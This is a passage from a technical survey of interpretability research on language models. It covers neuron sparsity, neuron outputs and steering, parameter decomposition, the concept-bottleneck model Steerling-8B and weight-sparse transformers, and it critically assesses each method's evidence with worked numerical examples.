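The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. The table covers the families of ordinary models, in which every token passes through the whole network.

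| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed falls as models grow. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Even if each neuron were easy to interpret, a complete explanation of one of the larger model's predictions would have to cover hundreds of thousands of them.

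Goodfire's own figure also looks less extreme when all the active neurons are counted. For each token in each layer, its test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. It also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes all tokens, and including those raises the proportion kept to about 18%. By ranking all the active neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

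The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A component called the router sends each token to certain experts, so an expert's neurons get tokens that have already been sorted. In two other models of this type, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Much of the apparent clarity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This check hasn't yet been run on the model Goodfire used, where a token's identity has less influence on the choice of expert.

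Explaining one behaviour may require far fewer neurons than predicting text in general, even if the model needs a hundred thousand for that. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace a particular output back to the MLP neurons that caused it, and they need about as few neurons as SAE latents to explain it.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

The earlier case against neurons relied mostly on the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

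One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the difference. It promotes the name "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its activating texts, because password cracking and the Gospels are unrelated, but it contributes the same name in both cases. An automated description based on the activating texts doesn't mention "John". The neuron also promotes the name through its negative pole, by subtracting its writing vector.

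This partly resolves the conflict with the Claude 3 Sonnet results. A neuron can be active in several unrelated contexts, as Templeton and colleagues observed, and still add only one concept to the stream. SAE latents have a similar gap between what activates them and what they promote. The two studies measured different things, so comparing the 1% figure with the 2024 ratings can't show that neurons are clearer than latents.

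The Fellows read a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which converts directions inside the model into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each later value changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. The J-lens averages these tables over many tokens, giving one fixed matrix for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. They propose a version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

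Any average can also hide effects that depend on context. If a neuron raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the others, its average effect is zero. The lens may also work poorly for variables that have no characteristic words, such as whether a piece of code performs addition. Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

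They also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which supports the old objection that knowledge is spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so one can examine them to see how the model recalls it, even though no single neuron controls the recall.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

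In practical work, neurons have the advantage of needing no training or labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had similarly found that trained probes did better than SAE latents. For steering, the neurons' writing vectors did about as well as trained methods. The neurons were selected based on both what activates them and what they write. Selecting SAE latents in a similar way substantially improved steering with them, so good selection may explain some of the neurons'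 success.

Neurons also make it easy to compare two versions of a model. Fine-tuning leaves a model with the same neurons in the same places, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron before and after. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately given to models. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they studied for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how.

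### Steering with sets of neurons

If a behaviour is spread over many neurons, one can try to change several together. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of neurons that produce a chosen behaviour. By "neuron" they mean an entry of an attention head's output, before the model projects it into the residual stream, not an MLP neuron.

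Their method compares the model's activations on prompts where it performs a task with its activations on prompts where it doesn't. It uses gradients to estimate which entries would help most if changed, then repeatedly revises which entries to change and by how much. The revisions matter because the effect of one change can depend on the others. For example, if a later step multiplies two values that are both 1, raising either to 2 increases the product by 1, but raising both increases it by 3.

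They tested this on twelve tasks. Some have the answer in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from "date, penguin, reindeer", and others don't, such as naming a country's capital. The comparison method, function vectors, builds one steering vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads and adds it to the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy without any examples in the prompt.

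| Task and model | No steering | Function vectors, best layer | 64 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in prompt, Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| Answer in prompt, Qwen3 8B | 3% | 43% | 98% |
| Answer not in prompt, Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 57% | 89% |
| Answer not in prompt, Qwen3 8B | 4% | 33% | 87% |

Sixty-four entries are fewer than 0.1% of those available. On AxBench, which also scores fluency and how well the output follows the instruction, the method needed larger sets to match recent steering methods. Changing 1,024 entries worked about as well as changing 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B or 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. With only 64, performance fell but was still on par with steering baselines that change the whole stream.

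The method needs examples of each concept (72 with the concept and 72 without it on AxBench), so, like LoRA, it has an advantage over an SAE latent chosen by its label.

### Real units and convenient controls

A set of entries can control a model well without being a unit of its computation. Ernst and colleagues compared the sets of 256 entries for 150 concepts they could steer in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts ranged from punctuation to religion, yet 81 entries each appeared in more than 80% of the sets. On average, therefore, at least a quarter of each set wasn't specific to its concept. The researchers suggest that these shared entries support text generation in general. But related concepts tended to have more similar sets, so the rest of a set probably carries some information about its concept.

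Another reason to doubt that these entries are natural units is that no nonlinear function acts separately on each entry of an attention head's output before the next weight matrix. As in the residual stream, nothing sets the entries apart from other directions, so sparse steering might work equally well after a random rotation. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

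But even an MLP neuron can be used in a way that has little to do with its normal function. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports the model's answers to "Who are you?" when it was pushed along each neuron's writing vector in turn. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be somebody or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus.

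The strongest pushes were 1.25 times as long as the typical activation in the stream. At that size, the result depends mostly on how later layers handle an extreme input, and the neuron's reading vectors play no part. Although the neuron is real, the experiment tests its writing direction, not the circumstances in which the model uses the neuron. The replies also came from a single question, and about a third of those under strong pushes changed when the researchers just grouped the prompts differently for processing.

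The texts that researchers examine can affect how they describe a neuron, but not the neuron itself. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has foreseen, so a description that fits ordinary text may fail where it matters most. With SAEs, the choice of text affects the latents themselves as well as their descriptions.

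Finally, a neuron can be too small a unit. In Apollo Research's example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and later layers use their combined output. Each neuron is part of the computation, but an accurate description of each one separately wouldn't mention squaring.

### Finding components in the weights

Some researchers therefore look for units in the model's weights that need not be neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits single neurons into smaller parts without running the model on any text. It scores every word in the vocabulary by comparing the word's vector with a neuron's weights. For neurons with one coherent concept, a few words get extreme scores and the rest score near zero.

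Kurtosis measures this pattern. It is 3 for scores that follow a bell curve, but about 98 if one word in a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0. Their method, ROTATE, rotates the neuron's weights to find directions with high kurtosis, which should correspond to separate concepts. It doesn't depend on sample texts, but it tends to find concepts tied to particular words. It also doesn't test how the parts it finds affect later layers.

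Parameter decomposition is more ambitious, because its components can span many neurons. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Dividing an MLP's output matrix into its neurons' writing vectors is already one such sum, and the aim is to find one that describes the computation better. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and on any given input the model should need only a few of them. For the $x^2$ example, a single piece could read the weighted sum of all ten neurons.

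Apollo Research published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. A later version from the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. It multiplies every piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed entirely, so the penalty trains the output to stay the same under many partial ablations, which SAE training does not do.

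Both methods recovered the intended mechanisms in small artificial networks, including one that stores five features in two dimensions. The first required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its training settings. The second reduced both problems and handled somewhat larger networks. The researchers already knew the correct decomposition of these networks, so the results are comparable to those of SAEs on planted features. A full language model is a much harder case.

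Using the weights doesn't remove every ambiguity. In the example where all training activations have the form $(c, c)$ and the next layer computes $2x_1$, the layer's weights are $(2, 0)$. A decomposition could keep them as one piece or split them:

$$(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, -1)$$

On the training data, the second piece always contributes $c - c = 0$, so only the first is needed. Both decompositions use one piece per input, and the training objective may not favour the correct one. But the second piece is still kept, whereas an SAE trained on the same activations has no record of it. On the new input $(0, 1)$, the two pieces contribute 1 and −1, which gives the correct output of 0.

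## Models trained to compute with named concepts

Researchers use SAEs, neurons and weight components to look for readable units in models that were not trained to have them. They can also choose the concepts first and train a model to compute its output from them. If this works, the model uses the concepts by design, and researchers don't have to search for them afterwards.

### The concept bottleneck

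Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. Such a model first computes a value for each concept on a fixed list, then computes its answer from those values alone. In an invented example, a bird classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "red breast" and 0.2 for "long beak". If the score for "robin" is three times the first value minus twice the second, the photograph scores 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. Someone who notices that the red breast is really a shadow can set that value to 0, and the score falls to −0.4.

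Training uses one loss for wrong answers and another for wrong concept values, so the data must include labels for the concepts too. Without the second loss, the "red breast" unit could represent anything that helps the model predict the answer.

A language model needs more concepts than anyone can list. When Ismail and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks to generative models in 2024, they added unlabeled units for whatever the named concepts miss. The interpretability company Guide Labs used the same idea in Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model it released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, so the results for Steerling-8B below are the developer's own.

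### How Steerling-8B splits its final activation

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Just before the model converts its last activation, $h$, into token scores, a concept module splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which are labeled in the training data. Each has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$, called its embedding, which works like an SAE latent's writing vector. The second part, $\hat{u}$, has the same form but comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, which are unlabeled. The third part, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder.

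A token's score is the dot product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_y$, so the score also splits into three parts. Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and the vector for "tenant" is (1, 0.5), which gives a score of 5. A known concept for landlord law contributes 0.9 × (2, 0) to $h$, a discovered concept contributes 0.7 × (0, 5), and the remainder is (1.2, 0.5). These parts add 1.8, 1.75 and 1.45 to the score. Setting the landlord concept to 0 and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 1.8. Clamping an SAE latent uses the same arithmetic, but here no further layers follow, so the effect on the scores is known in advance.

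The labels come from an automated system called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into a list of concepts, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus. Human raters saw the words most typical of a concept and scored how well different names fitted them. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

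Training combines four losses. The main one is for predicting the masked tokens. A concept loss compares the known activations with the labels, which give the concepts in a passage but not the tokens that express them. The model therefore combines its activations into a probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$$

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on three tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The loss pushes it towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 otherwise. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to rebuild what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct known concepts. An independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts.

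Two further measures are meant to make the model rely on the concepts. For much of training, the module often received the correct known concepts in place of its own predictions. Training also randomly set some of the remainder to zero (dropout).

### The case for built-in concepts

Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training favors variables that people can name. A direction extracted afterwards is therefore an estimate of how the model represents a concept, and the estimate varies with the extraction method. A concept embedding in Steerling-8B is one of the model's parameters, so it does not have to be estimated. The list of known concepts would also stay the same if the company retrained the model with another random seed.

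Training a model to compute with named concepts would solve several problems with SAEs. Two SAEs trained with different seeds can share fewer than half their latents, and a dictionary may have no latent for the concept somebody wants. In Steerling-8B, every concept on the list has a unit, and the name is chosen before the unit is trained rather than guessed from what activates it. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that these units detect their concepts in new text with a score of 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

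Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if specified variables help produce the output, have predictable effects and accurate names, and account for most of the prediction. They don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary on Guide Labs' website, likewise calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

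The argument is weaker for the discovered concepts, which make up three-quarters of the units. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the module that computes these concepts, not the transformer, so this part is close to an SAE trained alongside the model. People also have to work out what its units mean after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters.

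### Steering with a concept's own embedding

To steer Steerling-8B, researchers scale a concept's embedding to length one and add a multiple of it to the activation of every masked token, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. They choose the multiple for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same across concepts. If the scaled embedding's largest dot product with any token vector is 0.5 and the target effect is 10, the multiple is 20.

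The exact arithmetic at the output doesn't cover this procedure, because it changes the activation before ordinary transformer layers process it. The main training run used embeddings only after the last layer, so there was little reason to expect earlier layers to respond to them sensibly. When Madsen and colleagues steered a late checkpoint from that run, text quality fell sharply. Roughly a third of concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active in the concept module at any steering strength. Their explanation is that no concepts had been injected during training. An embedding can therefore be a parameter of the model without being a reliable steering vector.

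They fixed much of this by training the model to respond to injected embeddings. In four short phases of a further training run, they injected embeddings at tokens that express the concept. One loss trained the module to detect the injected concept, and another trained the model to write words typical of it. The table shows the results for 72 random concepts. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

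| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the further training, steering roughly equalled the earlier prompting result. That is much better than SAEs did against prompting in AxBench, but the comparison is uneven because the prompting score comes from the older checkpoint, and further training may have improved prompting too. The model also hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, which makes prompting harder. An earlier test of 100 concepts in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) got a combined score of 0.997 with steering and 0.029 without, but didn't compare steering with any other method.

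Combining averages also inflates the scores. Suppose one text gets 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another gets 0 for the concept and 2 for quality. Both averages are 1, so the combined score is 1, although neither text is useful. When Madsen and colleagues combined each text's ratings before averaging, the final model's score was 0.963 instead of 1.148.

Neither test compares the embeddings with directions extracted from the same model, which is the comparison needed to evaluate the argument for built-in concepts. Researchers could fit an SAE and make contrast vectors from Steerling-8B's own activations, then steer with the SAE features, the contrast vectors and the embeddings at the same layers. They should also include a control that assigns each concept a random vector and gives the model the same training in responding to it. If the random vectors steered equally well, the benefit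 would come from that training and not from the embedding's role in the output. In a shorter run, training the model to respond to the embeddings raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189.

Guide Labs also promotes steering with several concepts at once by adding their embeddings. However, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found pairs of vectors that each steer ordinary language models as intended but produce an unrelated task when added. Hewitt also found a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the results don't show how common such effects are. Similar effects might occur in Steerling-8B, because the layers that process an injected embedding are also nonlinear.

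### The cost in capability

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scores 48.2% and DeepSeek 7B scores 49.3%, each with about twice Steerling-8B's training compute. Four other models, with two to sixteen times its compute, score between 60.0% and 67.3%. LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, is the most similar of the four to Steerling-8B and scores 61.8% with about twice the compute. All of these models are old by late 2026.

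Madsen and colleagues blame part of the model's weakness on too little mathematics and code in the main training run, and on masking too many tokens late in that run, so the concept module isn't necessarily responsible for the gap. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on another set of benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five similar models.

Smaller models with and without the concept module give a cleaner comparison. Madsen and colleagues found that the module had only a small effect on how the loss falls as compute grows, and concluded that the penalty for interpretability is a fixed offset that doesn't grow with compute. The budgets they list for models without the module run only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 17, although they describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations,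 and it has no counterpart of the same size without the module. The conclusion is plausible for large models, since the module's share of the parameters falls to 4% at this size, but it is an extrapolation.

### What passes outside the concepts

The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to $h$. Suppose that in the "tenant" example the module mistakenly gives the landlord concept an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The concept now contributes 0.2 to the score, and the remainder grows to (2.8, 0.5) and contributes 3.05. The total is still 5, so the model writes the same text whether or not the module detects the concept.

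The split is therefore exact for any set of vectors, including random ones. An SAE on the last layer would also give an exact split if we counted its reconstruction error as a third part. The fact that the output layer reads the concept's direction is also weak evidence that the model depends on the concept, because almost any direction in the final activation changes some token's score. If the model depends on the concepts more than on arbitrary directions, it is because training sometimes removed the remainder.

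*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original design, which had no remainder, so everything had to pass through known or discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested this design in a smaller model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it, so they kept the remainder.

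Guide Labs's software description calls the remainder a "small correction term", and two results give some support for that. The concepts supply 87.6% of the size of the token scores after the further training, and Guide Labs reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the HellaSwag result, since a model can need the remainder while it learns and depend on it less later.

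But the percentage adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the known concepts contribute +5 to a score, the discovered concepts −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, although the whole net score comes from the remainder. The percentage also combines known and discovered concepts. Researchers could delete the remainder while the model predicts ordinary text and measure the rise in its prediction loss, then delete the discovered concepts as well. The second step would show how well the model can predict from the known concepts alone.

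A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related worry that training the units to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The "tenant" example shows how this could happen. The labels can train the module to predict the right concepts even if its predictions don't affect the output.

### What else a concept unit can carry

Even if the output depends on a unit, the unit's name may describe only part of what it represents. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The unit's contribution to each score would be correct, but someone who turned it down to avoid sports would also change how the model writes about men and women.

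Training can encourage a known unit to carry more information than its label, because its activation can take any value between 0 and 1. The model could use 0.83 for one kind of sports text and 0.87 for another, and both would satisfy the label. Giving the module the correct concepts during training prevents this, but Madsen and colleagues phased that out so that the model would learn to work from its own predictions. The independence loss doesn't prevent it either, because it only compares the known part with the discovered part and, in the further training, with the remainder.

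A direct test would be to take many texts with the same label for sports and try to predict gender from the "sports" activation. If this worked, the unit would carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers could also delete the remainder, replace all known activations with the correct labels, and measure the change in prediction loss. If the model predicted worse with the correct labels than with its own activations, those activations would contain something useful that the labels leave out. Some of this extra information could be harmless, such as how strongly a text expresses a concept.

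### The layers before the module

The concept module comes after the last layer, when the model has done nearly all its computation. To complete the sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, a model has to connect Bryant to California and then California to Sacramento. By the last layer, it needs only the information that makes "Sacramento" likely. A large contribution from a concept for state capitals would accurately describe that final step, but it wouldn't show how the model identified the state.

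This matters most for the uses that motivate interpretability, such as finding out why a model gave an answer. A model might recommend a medicine in the same words whether it relied on the patient's symptoms or on a hint from the user. Steerling-8B also estimates which words in the prompt influenced the output, which could help expose the hint, but it doesn't show the steps between the prompt and the output.

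Researchers could test this with pairs of prompts that lead to the same answer for different reasons. If the concept contributions differed reliably within the pairs, they would give some information about those reasons. A stronger test would change an intermediate variable, such as California, in an earlier layer and check whether the corresponding concept in the module changes along with the answer. If the answer changed but the listed concepts didn't, the concepts would be describing the output and not the computation behind it.

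### Adding requested concepts to an SAE

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, and most models people want to steer already exist. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) added named concepts to an SAE and left the model unchanged. They worked with image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors for other models to use.

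The researchers first scored the 65,536 latents of an ordinary SAE. A latent counted as interpretable if its activity matched a concept well, and as steerable if strengthening it made a vision-language model name that concept. Only 19% of latents were above average on both scores. The SAE also seemed to lack many concepts, including 27% of those on one list for its training dataset. The method may overstate this gap because it gives each latent only its best-matching concept, so a concept that always comes second counts as missing.

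They then kept the 30,000 latents with the highest combined scores, deleted the rest and added a unit for each requested concept that the remaining latents didn't cover. Training adjusted only the new units, with three aims:

- They should help to rebuild the activation, to make up for the deleted latents.
- Each should be active on images that a separate vision-language model matches with its concept.
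- When the new units read the rebuilt activation, they should find the same concepts again. This is meant to make them useful for steering.

The paper reports average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across two vision-language models and an image generator. The steerability average should be about 12%, because it seems to include the sum of two 7% improvements for one model instead of their mean. Steerability gains ranged from 27.5% in one vision-language model to 2.1% in the image generator.

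Most of the improvement comes from deleting weak latents. The table gives the scores for one of the vision-language models.

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Latents kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Combined | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Deleting low-scoring latents raises the average score even if no individual latent improves. The added units are the most interpretable group, but they steer slightly worse than the original latents that were kept. Their main benefit is covering requested concepts while steering better than the average original latent.

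These units have names from the start, like Steerling-8B's known concepts, but their directions are still learned after the model has been trained. The third aim checks only whether the new units can detect their own output. The model's later layers take no part in that training, so, like the standard SAE objective, it doesn't test whether those layers use the units' directions.

### Training with sparse weights

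Some researchers train models whose computation is easier to follow, without choosing any concepts in advance. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. A neuron in an ordinary model may take input from thousands of entries of the residual stream, each through its own weight. If all but four of those weights are zero, researchers have only four input connections to investigate.

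*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares weight-sparse models with dense ones that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

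*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found simple explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, far more than in dense models. A single weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so it rarely has a simple explanation.

Sparse weights throughout a network address the part of the problem that Steerling-8B leaves open, because they let researchers follow a variable from layer to layer and check which later parts use it. But nobody chooses the variables in advance, so researchers still have to work out what each one means, and a concept they want to steer may have no unit of its own.

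The 2025 paper also tries to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two. Sparse and dense layers can then be mixed in a single forward pass that still predicts text well. This might let people find a variable in the sparse model and use it to steer the dense one. However, the sparse model and its bridges are fitted to the dense model after it has been trained, so a direction carried across would need the same tests as an SAE latent to show whether the dense model uses it.
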